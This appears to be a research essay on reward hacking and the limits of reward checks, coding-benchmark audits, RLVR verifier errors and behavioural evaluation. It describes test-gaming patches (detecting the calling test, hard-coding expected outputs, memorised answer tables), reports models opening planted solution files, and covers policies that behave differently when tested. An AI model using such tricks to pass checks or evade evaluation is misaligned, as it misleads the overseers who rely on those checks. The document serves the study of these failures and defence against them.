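Each x is a score from 0 to 1, each w is its weight, and a negative α gives the worst scores more influence. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 for shape and 0.8 for plasma current. With equal weights and α at −5, its reward is 0.84. If the designers add a coil-balance term on which the policy scores 0.1, the reward drops to 0.13. Leaving the term out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but a reviewer comparing the weights would not see the omission.

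A tool could instead flag every measured quantity that has no reward term. The policies in Switzerland received 92 measurements, so most of these warnings would be false. Many omissions are also deliberate. Degrave and colleagues argue that a good reward specifies as little as possible, so that the algorithm is free to find a solution. When they rewarded only the plasma's position and current, the policy produced a less elongated plasma, which removed a vertical instability that no reward term covered. Other limits were in the conditions for ending an episode, so a reviewer who read only the reward terms would miss them.

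A list of the machine's limits from the engineers who run it can give a reviewer a better basis for comparison. The reviewer can check that each limit has a reward term, an end condition or a separate protection system. This static check is useful, but it can find omissions only for limits on the list.

### Rewards for a whole episode

*goodhart* also cannot catch what Sheridan calls "episode-level aggregation traps", such as the Sharpe ratio. In its simplest form, this ratio is a trader's average profit divided by the standard deviation of the profits, so steady gains score higher than erratic ones.

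Suppose an agent trades for three days and its reward is the mean daily profit divided by the standard deviation of those profits. If it earns 1 and 3 on the first two days, a profit of 2 on the last day gives a reward of 2.4, while a profit of 8 gives 1.4. If it earns 7 and 9 on the first two days, a profit of 2 gives 2.0 and a profit of 8 gives 9.8.

This reward cannot be written as a value f for each day's profit, added up over the episode. After profits of 1 and 3, the ratio is higher if the next profit is 2 than if it is 8, so f(2) would have to be greater than f(8). After profits of 7 and 9, the ratio is higher if the next profit is 8, so f(8) would also have to be greater than f(2).

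A programmer can still implement the reward by recording the profits and giving the agent the ratio as its reward at the end, and the training algorithm can work with that. But a tool that requires one number for the final reward has no correct number to use, because the ratio depends on everything the agent did.

A reward that divides an episode's mean daily return by its standard deviation can favour a strategy that loses money. Suppose a strategy earns about 1 on a normal day, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but has a 1 per cent chance each day of losing 150. On average it loses about 0.5 a day. In a 20-day episode it has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding any such loss, and its ratio is then about 10. One large loss lowers the ratio only to about −0.2, because it also makes the standard deviation much bigger. The ratio averages about 8 over many episodes, so training would favour this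 strategy. A reviewer could find the flaw by hand, but only by working through whole episodes and knowing how often the market produces such losses.

### An audit of coding tasks

Developers often train coding agents on bugs from real software. The agent reads a bug report, called an issue, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. It gets a reward if the tests for that bug then pass. The tests cover only some inputs, so a patch can pass them all without fixing the bug.

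Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how easily wrong patches pass tests on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of issues from open-source Python projects. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of a reference fix known to work, and asked it for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Of the 127 patches Rajan ran, 25 passed, on 14 different tasks.

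A passing patch might be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. On each of the other 11, or 22.4 per cent of the 49, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. One of these patches checked which function had called it and skipped the proper fix only inside the two test functions. Another returned the exact text that a test expected.

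Rajan repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it any of the reference fix.

| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4 per cent | 8.2 per cent |
| Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8 per cent | 21.8 per cent |
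| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix (average of three runs) | 32.0 per cent | 10.2 per cent |

The last column is a stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on unrelated input may be a valid alternative. Rajan read the Sonnet 4 patches and counted only those that looked like cheating, which gave a rate of 16.3 per cent.

The tests were the same throughout, so the rise from 22.4 to 57.8 per cent came entirely from the attacker. Repeated attempts also raised the rate. Each run with Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 or 29 tasks, but the three runs together exploited 35, or 71 per cent. An attacker with unlimited skill and patience could exploit nearly every task, because a program that stores the right answer for each tested input can be wrong on all the others. Readers therefore cannot interpret an exploit rate without knowing which attacker was used, what it could see and how many tries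 it had. Rajan recommends reporting the attacker and repeating the runs.

The rate's implications for an agent in training are less clear. The agent would not normally see the reference fix, which makes cheating harder. But it may attempt similar tasks thousands of times and get a reward whenever a trick works, while the attacker proposed at most three patches per task in each run.

The sample is also small and narrow. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one whose reference fix did not pass. The remaining 49 all come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if the sample were random, 11 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 36 per cent. Models from one family wrote both the attacks and the comparison inputs, and the inputs could have missed some differences.

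If weak tests inflate scores, models should do better on exploitable tasks. Rajan checked this with 134 sets of published results. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run, models passed 28.6 percentage points more often than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to arise because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or otherwise, so high scores on a task are not good evidence that its tests are weak. A smaller effect remained when Rajan pooled three attacker runs and compared exploitable tasks with others that the attacker could pass.

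### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also looked for wrong patches that were already in training data. The SWE-smith project, which created a collection of artificial bugs, released 5,016 records of an agent's work that it had used to train another coding model. Each record had been kept because its patch passed the tests.

Rajan ran 873 of the patches whose text differed from the reference fix. Of these, 530 also behaved differently on at least one input, and 169 (19.4 per cent) did so on an input that the issue described. A language model then reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9 per cent of the 873. The others mostly differed in harmless ways, such as the order of results. When a second model's review is included, the share is 6.4 per cent counting only the patches both reviewers called wrong, and 10.5 per cent counting those that either did.

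One of the wrong patches recognised the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. Another dropped a security check that required an encrypted connection. Rajan found a slightly lower rate of wrong fixes, 5.4 per cent, in data from R2E-Gym, another training set.

No person labelled any of these cases, so mistakes the models share could affect the rates. The evidence for individual patches is much firmer. After a second pass through the SWE-smith data, Rajan had 324 suspected wrong fixes in total, 290 of them with a new test that the reference fix passes and the suspect patch fails. A developer can rerun those tests without relying on a model's judgment, but a person still has to decide whether each one checks something the issue requires.

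Agents submit wrong fixes on their own less often than an attacker can produce them on request. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the attacker exploited 9 of 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from leading models, or 0.9 per cent. TestJack, another auditing method, rejected 43.5 per cent of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts. Rajan also counted a fix as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9 per cent is a lower bound. Even with these differences, the gap is too large to treat either figure as the true rate.

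### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail a patch that solves the problem, perhaps because the test requires a particular error message that wasn't in the issue. The agent then gets no reward for good work, and its benchmark score is too low. Tests that accept wrong work, by contrast, reward the agent for cheating and make its score too high.

When tests reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones, the errors can cancel out in the score. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject 10 of its correct patches and accept 10 wrong ones. Its score of 50 is correct, but if the same tests were used in training, a fifth of its rewards would go to wrong patches.

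According to Rajan, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct work in at least 59.4 per cent of 138 hard tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark of 500. The rate is probably higher among hard tasks than elsewhere, because a test that rejects correct patches makes a task look hard. Rajan's 22.4 per cent measures the opposite error, tests that accept wrong work, so the audit's finding neither supports nor contradicts it.

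In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. Broken tasks can reject correct work or accept wrong work, so this figure is not comparable with Rajan's either. The benchmark's maintainers later spent 404 engineer-hours on a new version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and still found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch.

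Repairing tests that accept wrong work can make them reject correct work. Rajan used a language model to write extra tests that would block the known exploits. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work if added. Running each new test on both the reference fix and the exploit catches this error, and it matters more than a model's assessment of the test. In one set of repairs, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

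### Reward that rises while correctness falls

Even if only a few wrong answers pass at first, training can make them more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as test results.) Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is

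p × (1 − q)

Training raises p, because p is the average reward. For small changes, correctness falls whenever

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

Suppose the grader accepts half of the answers and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40 per cent of all answers are correct. After some training it accepts 52 per cent, and a quarter of those are wrong. The reward is higher, but only 39 per cent of the answers are now correct.

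Moya and colleagues identify two causes of growth in q. First, each accepted answer makes similar answers more likely, so wrong answers gain more influence as they become more common. Second, a change that helps the policy write correct answers may help it write accepted wrong ones even more. For example, paying close attention to the tested inputs helps the policy write a real fix, but helps it more in writing a table of memorised outputs. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and slow the growth of cheating.

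In the researchers' simple one-step simulations, the result depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10 per cent, reward and correctness both improved. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the beginning.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, cheating and failed answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. They designed the task to make cheating easy, so how far accuracy fell is weak evidence about ordinary projects.

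A developer watching this run would have seen an almost perfect reward curve. Moya and colleagues prove that a more detailed training record would not have helped by itself. Their argument compares two cases with the same grader, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and weights. An alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often in the two cases.

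A person reading the answers could use their knowledge of the rules to notice that the digits are wrong. The theorem does not cover this case because that knowledge is extra information about correctness. Developers therefore have to get this information from somewhere other than the grader.

### Checking a fraction of the passing answers

Developers often have a better check, such as a longer set of tests or an expert's review, but lack the resources to apply it to every answer. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used such audits during training to make answers like the wrong ones they had caught less likely. The model's test answers were 97.2 per cent correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 per cent correct when they audited a random quarter of them.

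Random audits did not work as well in a more realistic setting. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the weak grader ran. At the start of the experiment, 24 per cent of its answers passed by cheating.

The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If k of K answers pass and the rest fail, the strength of the push towards each passing answer is

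√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

In a group of 16 answers, a passing answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0.25 if 15 pass. An undetected cheat has the most influence when few other answers pass, so Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes first.

Li and colleagues also changed the penalty for cheating. A passing answer earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the passing answers in a group are cheats and drop to 0.5 when caught, every answer in the group has the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. Li and colleagues gave caught cheats −2.5 instead, as far below a failure as a pass is above it, so the model learned to avoid them.

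| Passing answers audited | Answers that passed by cheating in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53 per cent |
| A third, chosen individually at random | 46 to 56 per cent |
| A third, in randomly chosen groups | 36 to 52 per cent |
| A third, in groups with the fewest passes | Close to zero |

Each range covers three training runs. The successful method also needed about half as many audits as the random ones, because the audit budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped. Another comparison, in which the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, showed that the penalty was essential. When caught cheats got the same reward as failures, 46 per cent of answers late in training were still cheats, and with the larger penalty almost none were.

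A budget of 20 per cent was also enough, but with a budget of 10 per cent the cheating persisted, at rates of 40 and 45 per cent in two runs. Making the corrections about three times as large made the 10 per cent budget work in a single run.

Stopping the cheating did not clearly make the model better at programming. On new LeetCode problems, the researchers found no detectable difference in accuracy between auditing the groups with the fewest passes and auditing random groups. In their other environment, an arithmetic game, the share of correct answers was 5.3 percentage points higher with the targeted audits in the one run they compared.

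Li and colleagues could often predict the outcome from the starting model. They measured, on about 1,000 prompts, whether the corrected rewards would on balance push the model towards or away from its cheating answers. The direction of this push predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with predictions recorded in advance. This is a dynamic check, and it needs reliable labels for the model's answers.

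The experiments used small models, short training runs and a better check that needed few resources and was assumed to always be right. If that check also accepts some kinds of wrong work, training could push the model towards those instead.

### What analysis before a run can establish

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), as Rajan describes it, proves that some tasks are faulty before any agent tries them. For example, a task's instructions might ask for a list in descending order while a test expects ascending order. No policy can produce a program that satisfies both.

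Such a proof is conclusive only for the tasks it covers. If an analyser finds no contradiction, the tests may still accept wrong patches, and this result gives no estimate of how many.

Developers can also test a grader before training by giving it answers they know are wrong. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks by corrupting the reference outputs in 780 ways, such as shuffling rows, adding noise or replacing numbers with blanks. Thirty-five graders accepted no clearly wrong output. Four accepted outputs that were outside their stated precision. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table of optimum points with all the locations missing.

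This is a dynamic check, but it needs no agent or language model. It also found weaknesses that attackers had missed. A coding agent told to look for shortcuts had spent up to an hour on each task and failed to cheat on any of the 61 it finished, including four of the five with faulty graders.

### Environments with planted flaws

The audits above measure what a grader would accept. Researchers can measure how often agents take an available shortcut by planting one and recording which agents use it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did this for 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. They added a folder called "admin" that contained the reference solution and the tests, and a program that logged every access to those files. They then ran five models with five different instructions.

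| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 per cent | 11.8 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 per cent | 17.4 per cent | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 per cent | 15.9 per cent | 0 per cent |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 per cent | 25.0 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 per cent | 59.8 per cent | 16.3 per cent |

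Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers rarely know in advance which shortcut to forbid. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, but this could be chance because each condition had fewer than 90 tasks.

The log records whether an agent opened the files, so no judge has to decide that, but it doesn't settle whether opening them was cheating. The researchers describe the folder's README file as a sign that agents should not explore the folder, but its text only explains what the solutions and tests are for. An agent with no other instructions could reasonably treat looking as allowed. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. Under the log, this run counts as a hack, just as a concealed copy would. Hack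 rates under an explicit ban are easier to interpret.

Roth and colleagues call their benchmark "sound but not complete", meaning that every recorded hack is a real access to the files, but agents may also cheat in ways the log cannot detect. An agent that left the folder alone and exploited a weak test would count as honest, so if one accepts the researchers' definition of cheating, the rates are lower bounds on it.

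How often a model takes one planted shortcut is also a poor guide to its behaviour with another. The researchers tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating. All four cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, none cheated on more than 2 per cent. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

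## How to state what a check cannot detect

A warning such as Roth and colleagues' "sound but not complete" easily gets lost. A tool prints "passed", somebody copies the word into a report, and the person who approves the training run has to guess what the check covers.

A statement of limits is the part of an evaluation report that explains which failures the check could not have detected and why. At its simplest, it replaces "safe" with "no flaw of types A to F found". The word "safe" describes how a trained agent will behave, but a static check runs before that agent exists. The replacement covers only six kinds of mistake in the written reward, and another reviewer can check it.

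### The risk that remains after a pass

Suppose a project can have two kinds of flaw. A visible flaw is in the written reward, where a static check can look for it. An invisible flaw is somewhere else, for example in the simulator. Each kind occurs in 20 per cent of projects, independently of the other. The check finds 90 per cent of visible flaws and never raises a false alarm. These figures are hypothetical, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow for 1,000 projects:

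| Flaws in the project | Projects | Projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 640 |
| Visible only | 160 | 16 |
| Invisible only | 160 | 160 |
| Both | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

Before the check, 360 of the 1,000 projects (36 per cent) have a flaw. Afterwards, 180 of the 820 that passed (about 22 per cent) still have one. Of those 180, 20 have a visible flaw and the other 160 have only an invisible one. A reader who sees "passed" next to "90 per cent recall" could easily think the remaining risk is about 2 per cent, which counts only the 20 projects with a visible flaw.

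If v is the chance of a visible flaw, h the chance of an invisible one and r the recall, then

chance of any flaw after a pass = 1 − (1 − v)(1 − h) / (1 − vr)

Raising the check's recall from 90 to 100 per cent lowers the result only from 22 to 20 per cent. A separate test that caught 70 per cent of the invisible flaws, again without false alarms, would lower it to about 9 per cent. A mediocre test of something nobody has examined can therefore lower the result much more than perfecting the check the developers already have.

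The two kinds of flaw are probably correlated in practice, since a careless team may make both. Suppose half of the projects with a visible flaw also have an invisible one, compared with one in eight of the others. Invisible flaws still occur in 20 per cent of projects overall, but a pass now lowers the chance of any flaw from 30 to about 15 per cent, because it is some evidence that the team was careful.

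A pass can also be weaker evidence than the formula implies. If a team keeps adjusting its description of the reward until the warnings stop, the recall measured on unadjusted descriptions no longer applies. With an effective recall of 45 per cent, the risk after a pass in the original example is about 30 per cent.

Nobody knows v or h for real projects, so evaluators should not report a figure like 22 per cent. They can give the recall for visible flaws, if anyone has measured it, and state that it does not apply to other flaws.

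### What to put in the statement

A useful statement begins with the exact version of everything involved. According to Sheridan, version 0.1.0 of *goodhart* had 40 rules, four fewer than version 1.0.0. One of the four new rules checks for rewards that are only ever negative, and another checks for a discount factor that does not suit the length of the task. If a team reports "passed *goodhart*" without a version number, readers cannot tell whether the tool checked for those two problems. The list of failures that the tool cannot catch is the same for both versions, so the new rules do not enable it to detect simulator exploits or wrong goals.

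Version numbers are easy to mistype, and people sometimes change a file without changing its number. A hash, or checksum, identifies a file more reliably, because in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The Python Package Index publishes one for each release of *goodhart*, and the evaluators can do the same for the reward file, the configuration and any reward network.

The statement should also list which inputs the check read and which it had only by name. With *goodhart*, a user can type a few numbers on the command line, supply a configuration file, annotate the reward function or let the tool inspect an environment automatically. A pass based on a goal of 1, a penalty of 0.01 and a limit of 500 steps covers only those three numbers.

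Describing a reward to the tool usually requires judgements, and there may be dozens. Sheridan's Reward Failure Dataset includes a reason for each flag, but a short statement needs only the judgements that could reverse the result, preferably with the value at which it would reverse. For CoastRunners, the decisive judgement was whether the targets reappear. A reader who knows the game can quickly correct a mistake about this, but only if the report states the judgement.

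### Flaw types and measured recall

For each type of flaw the check looks for, the evaluators should give the check's recall and the cases they used to measure it. A rule's name is not evidence that the rule works. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined 350 mistakes that the developers of three popular tools for checking Java programs had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 21 arose because the rule was badly designed, nine because its code did not match its description, and 101 because the tool did not handle some feature of the language or a library.

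Of the 350 mistakes, 80 were misses and 270 were false alarms. Users see false alarms on their screens but not misses, so these counts don't show that misses are rarer. When Cui and colleagues searched for new mistakes with an automated method, they found 12 misses and two false alarms.

Their method was a form of metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer, then checks whether the tool's answer matches the prediction. It would suit reward checkers too. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, so if a warning about standing still disappears after doubling, the tool has a fault. This approach needs no collection of known flaws, but it can find only inconsistencies and cannot estimate recall.

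Counts are better than percentages for reporting recall because they show the sample size. If a check found 27 of 30 known flaws, its recall was 90 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 97 per cent. The reader also needs to know who wrote the test cases, since a tool's author may unconsciously choose flaws that the tool can find. If nobody has measured the recall, as seems to be the case for *goodhart*, the entry should be "not measured".

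Listing the types also keeps readers from assuming that a tool with excellent recall for every rule it has will find most defects, when it could find very few. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which static analysers found only 4.5 per cent of the defects in a collection from real programs. Research of this kind has generally found that most missed defects either matched none of the tools' rules or were specific to the program's purpose.

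The statement should name each failure the check cannot detect and explain why. A later version of the tool may catch a failure that was missed because of a missing rule, but if two goals earned identical rewards in training, no later version can tell from the reward which one the agent learned. Each entry should also name a test that could find the failure, in enough detail for someone to run it. "Red-team the grader" is too vague because it doesn't specify the attacking model, which heavily affected the exploit rates Rajan measured.

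The last part lists changes that void the result, including edits to the reward. A change to something the check did not cover can also void the result if one of the human judgements depends on it, such as a game update that makes targets reappear.

### A statement for an invented walking robot

Heron is a hypothetical two-legged robot that learns to walk across a warehouse floor in a simulator. In each 20-second episode, it earns 1 point for every metre it walks. Every second, it also earns twice its style score, a number between 0 and 1 from a network trained on people's ratings of walking clips. If it falls, it loses 10 points and the episode ends. Training starts from a policy that can already walk a little.

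The developers check the reward with an equally invented tool, StrideCheck. Their complete statement takes up about a page.

**Statement of limits: Heron walking reward, 2 October 2026**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | No flaw of types A to F found in the reward as we described it. We have not tested whether a trained robot is safe. |
| Version | Reward file, revision 41. Configuration heron-07. StrideCheck 3.2 with every rule switched on. File hashes attached. |
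| Read by the tool | Our description of the reward, and the episode length, discount factor and training settings in the configuration. |
| Named but not read | Simulator, floor layouts, style network (style_v5), starting policy. |
| Our judgements | A standing robot gets a style score of 0.2, the average over 200 simulated poses. The result for type A reverses above 0.8. The starting policy usually stays upright for 20 seconds. The result for type A also reverses if it usually falls within 11 seconds. |
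| Flaw types and recall | A, standing still: 27 of 30. B, ending the episode early: 28 of 30. C, rewards the robot can collect repeatedly: 24 of 30. D, unsafe shaping: 30 of 30. E, rewards too rare to learn from: 19 of 30. F, penalties that outweigh progress: not measured. Another team wrote the test cases. |
| Void if | Anyone changes the reward, configuration, style network, starting policy, simulator or tool version, or plans to use the robot anywhere except on level indoor floors. |

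**Failures this check could not have found**

| Possible failure | Why the check could not find it | Test that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot follows the painted lanes instead of its commanded direction | Both goals earn the same reward in our training layouts | Turn or remove the lanes in the simulator and watch where it walks |
| The robot gains speed from an error in the simulator | The tool did not read the physics code | Compare the robot's energy with the work its motors do, and rerun the policy in a second physics engine |
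| The style network gives high scores to a harmful gait | The tool had only the network's name and weight | Have people rate videos of the trained robot's highest-scoring walks |
| The motors overheat | The reward has no term for temperature | Compare the reward with the hardware team's list of limits, and log temperatures on a treadmill |
| One training run produces a worse robot than another | The check gives every run the same result | Test each trained policy before installing it |

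The thresholds under "our judgements" come from simple arithmetic. A clumsy walker that covers 1 metre per second with a style score of 0.3 earns 1.6 points per second, or 32 per episode. A standing robot with a style score of 0.2 earns 0.4 points per second, or 8 per episode. The standing robot would need a style score of 0.8 to match the clumsy walker. If the walker falls, it also loses 10 points, so it has to stay up for just over 11 seconds to earn more than the standing robot.

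If a colleague measures a score of 0.85 for standing robots in a new version of the style network, the threshold in the table shows that the result no longer holds. Without the threshold, the colleague would have to repeat the analysis to find out whether the change mattered.

The statement also shows that the evidence for "no flaw of types A to F found" is weaker for some types than for others. The tool missed 11 of the 30 test cases for type E, and nobody knows how often it misses type F. A reviewer with an extra hour should probably use it to check for those two types.

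A script can record the versions and hashes, and list every file or program that the configuration names but the tool never opened. A person who understands the robot still has to make the judgements and write the table of undetectable failures.

### Advisories, "soundy" analysis and financial audits

The eight advisories in *goodhart* are the closest existing thing to a statement of the limits of reward checks. Sheridan lists their subjects as physics exploits, wrong goals, rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them, tasks with constraints, environments that change during training, learned rewards, missing constraints, and rewards calculated over a whole episode. Each advisory appears when the configuration matches a pattern, such as including a learned reward.

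Printing only the warnings whose patterns match the configuration is better than printing all eight every time, because the user isn't shown warnings that seem irrelevant. But a warning that applies may be missing because the configuration didn't match its pattern. Printing all eight subjects with "applies", "does not apply" or "not determined" would avoid this.

The advisories are also easy to miss. If a company's automatic approval system checks only whether the reward passed, it treats a reward that triggered several advisories but no critical findings the same as one that triggered neither.

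Researchers in software analysis have argued for years about how to disclose such gaps. When Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues published *In Defense of Soundiness* in 2015, they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without deliberate gaps. For example, JavaScript's eval command runs a piece of text as code. An analyser usually can't know what the text will be, so many analysers treat the command as if it did nothing.

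The researchers accept this as a reasonable compromise, since assuming that the command could do anything would produce many useless warnings. They propose the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers most of a language fully and has specific, well-identified gaps. They object that papers often mention the gaps only in passing, which leads casual readers to conclude that there are none.

They also criticise disclosures that are accurate but uninformative. An author may claim that an analysis is sound apart from two features, when nearly every real program uses both. The equivalent for rewards would be "no flaws found, apart from any in learned components" in a report on a chatbot whose whole reward comes from a learned model. To be useful, the report has to state how much of the reward the exception covers. In a typical episode, Heron's clumsy walker gets 20 points for distance and 12 for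 style, and the tool could not examine the source of the style points, which are more than a third of the total.

Livshits and colleagues recommend comparing an analysis with what programs do when they run. Developers can check a reward description in the same way. Before training, they can run 20 episodes with random actions, add up the rewards the environment gives and compare the totals with those the description predicts. A large difference means the description is wrong, but the check can miss errors that only appear in situations random actions never reach.

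A later article in Communications of the ACM explains soundiness as soundness except in cases that the technology cannot handle yet. "Yet" implies that the technology could eventually handle them, which is reasonable for a missing rule but too optimistic for a wrong goal that depends on the random seed.

Auditors of company accounts have used limitation paragraphs for much longer. International auditing standards require them to explain that they provide reasonable assurance, a high level of assurance but not a guarantee that an audit will find every material misstatement. The standard wording adds that fraud is harder to detect than error because it may involve forgery or deliberate omissions. Giving a reason is useful, but nearly the same paragraph appears in every report, so an investor cannot learn from it what the auditors could not examine at that company.

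### What 300 clean runs establish

Dynamic checks need statements of limits too. Suppose the developers train Heron, run it 300 times and see no falls. They cannot conclude that it never falls. If it falls with probability f on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no falls in n runs is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The largest f that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving for f gives approximately

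f = 3 / n

By the rule of three, if the robot doesn't fall in 300 runs, the developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of falls is below about 1 per cent. A robot that makes 500 trips a day could still average up to five falls a day. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 runs without a fall.

The rule depends on the runs being independent, and often they are not. If the 300 runs are 30 repeats on each of ten floor layouts, and Heron always falls on certain kinds of floor, the repeats add almost no information. The developers have in effect tested ten floors, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The statement should therefore give the number of distinct layouts as well as the number of runs.

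Repairs during testing also reduce what the runs can establish. If Heron falls on run 180 and then completes 120 runs without a fall after the developers fix the fault, only those 120 runs apply to the repaired robot. The limit is then about 2.5 per cent. If the developers had left the robot unrepaired and reported one fall in 300 runs, the limit would be about 1.6 per cent.

The program that detects failures can also miss some. Shihab and colleagues reported a recall of 81.7 per cent for their detectors of reward hacking, which they developed on 15 environments and five training algorithms. If a detector with that recall flags nothing in 300 runs, the upper limit on the true failure rate rises from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. This small correction assumes that recall is the same for a new robot, which is outside the conditions studied.

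The figure applies only to the conditions of the test. Heron's 300 clean runs on dry, level floors give no limit on its failure rate on wet ones. They also cover only one policy, so the developers would have to repeat the test after retraining with a new seed.

### Policies that behave differently when tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this dependence on test conditions into a theorem. It concerns what an evaluator can learn about an agent by watching its behaviour, and it rests on three assumptions:

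- The evaluator observes the agent in only a finite set of situations.
- The agent's behaviour can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a prompt.
- There are two possible policies that behave identically throughout the test and differently outside it.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of that kind can show which of the two policies the agent has. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of each observation and each action the agent takes in response. Two policies that choose every action with the same probabilities during the test therefore produce every possible record with the same probability, so more data from the same test doesn't help distinguish them.

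The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility. It does not apply to an agent in a tiny grid where the evaluator can test every situation with every signal. It establishes that a perfect score alone cannot rule out the bad policy, but not how likely training is to produce that policy.

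The rule of three still holds, because it puts an upper bound on the failure rate for situations drawn in the same way as the test runs, and the theorem is about situations the test never included.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava in a ten-by-ten grid. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment they appear only half the time, although the lava is just as dangerous. One agent always takes the safe path. Another takes that path only when it sees enough guardrails, and otherwise takes a shortcut.

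| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe path | 0.009 per cent | 0.024 per cent |
| Takes the safe path only with guardrails | 0.008 per cent | 48.381 per cent |

Each figure comes from 100,000 episodes, so the test measured the second agent's failure rate very precisely, but the rate in deployment was about 6,000 times higher. Santos-Grueiro wrote both agents' rules by hand, so the simulation illustrates the problem but gives no evidence that training produces such agents. An evaluator who thought of removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have found the problem almost immediately.

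Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. On new questions with the original prompts, the model chose the right label every time. With reworded prompts, only a third of its 2,880 answers contained a valid label, and 959 of those 960 were the evaluation label. This experiment shows that a model can learn to react to a particular phrase, but it is weak evidence that this model could recognise a test by its meaning.

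The paper also gives a limit on how much behaviour can change between a test and deployment:

largest difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I)

The difference in behaviour is the largest gap between test and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. I is the mutual information between what the agent observes and whether it is being tested. It is 0 if the observations reveal nothing about whether the agent is being tested, and about 0.69 (in natural units) if they always reveal it and test and deployment are equally common. If I is 0.005, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The formula guarantees a difference of at most 1 point only if I is no more than 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if I is above 0.5.

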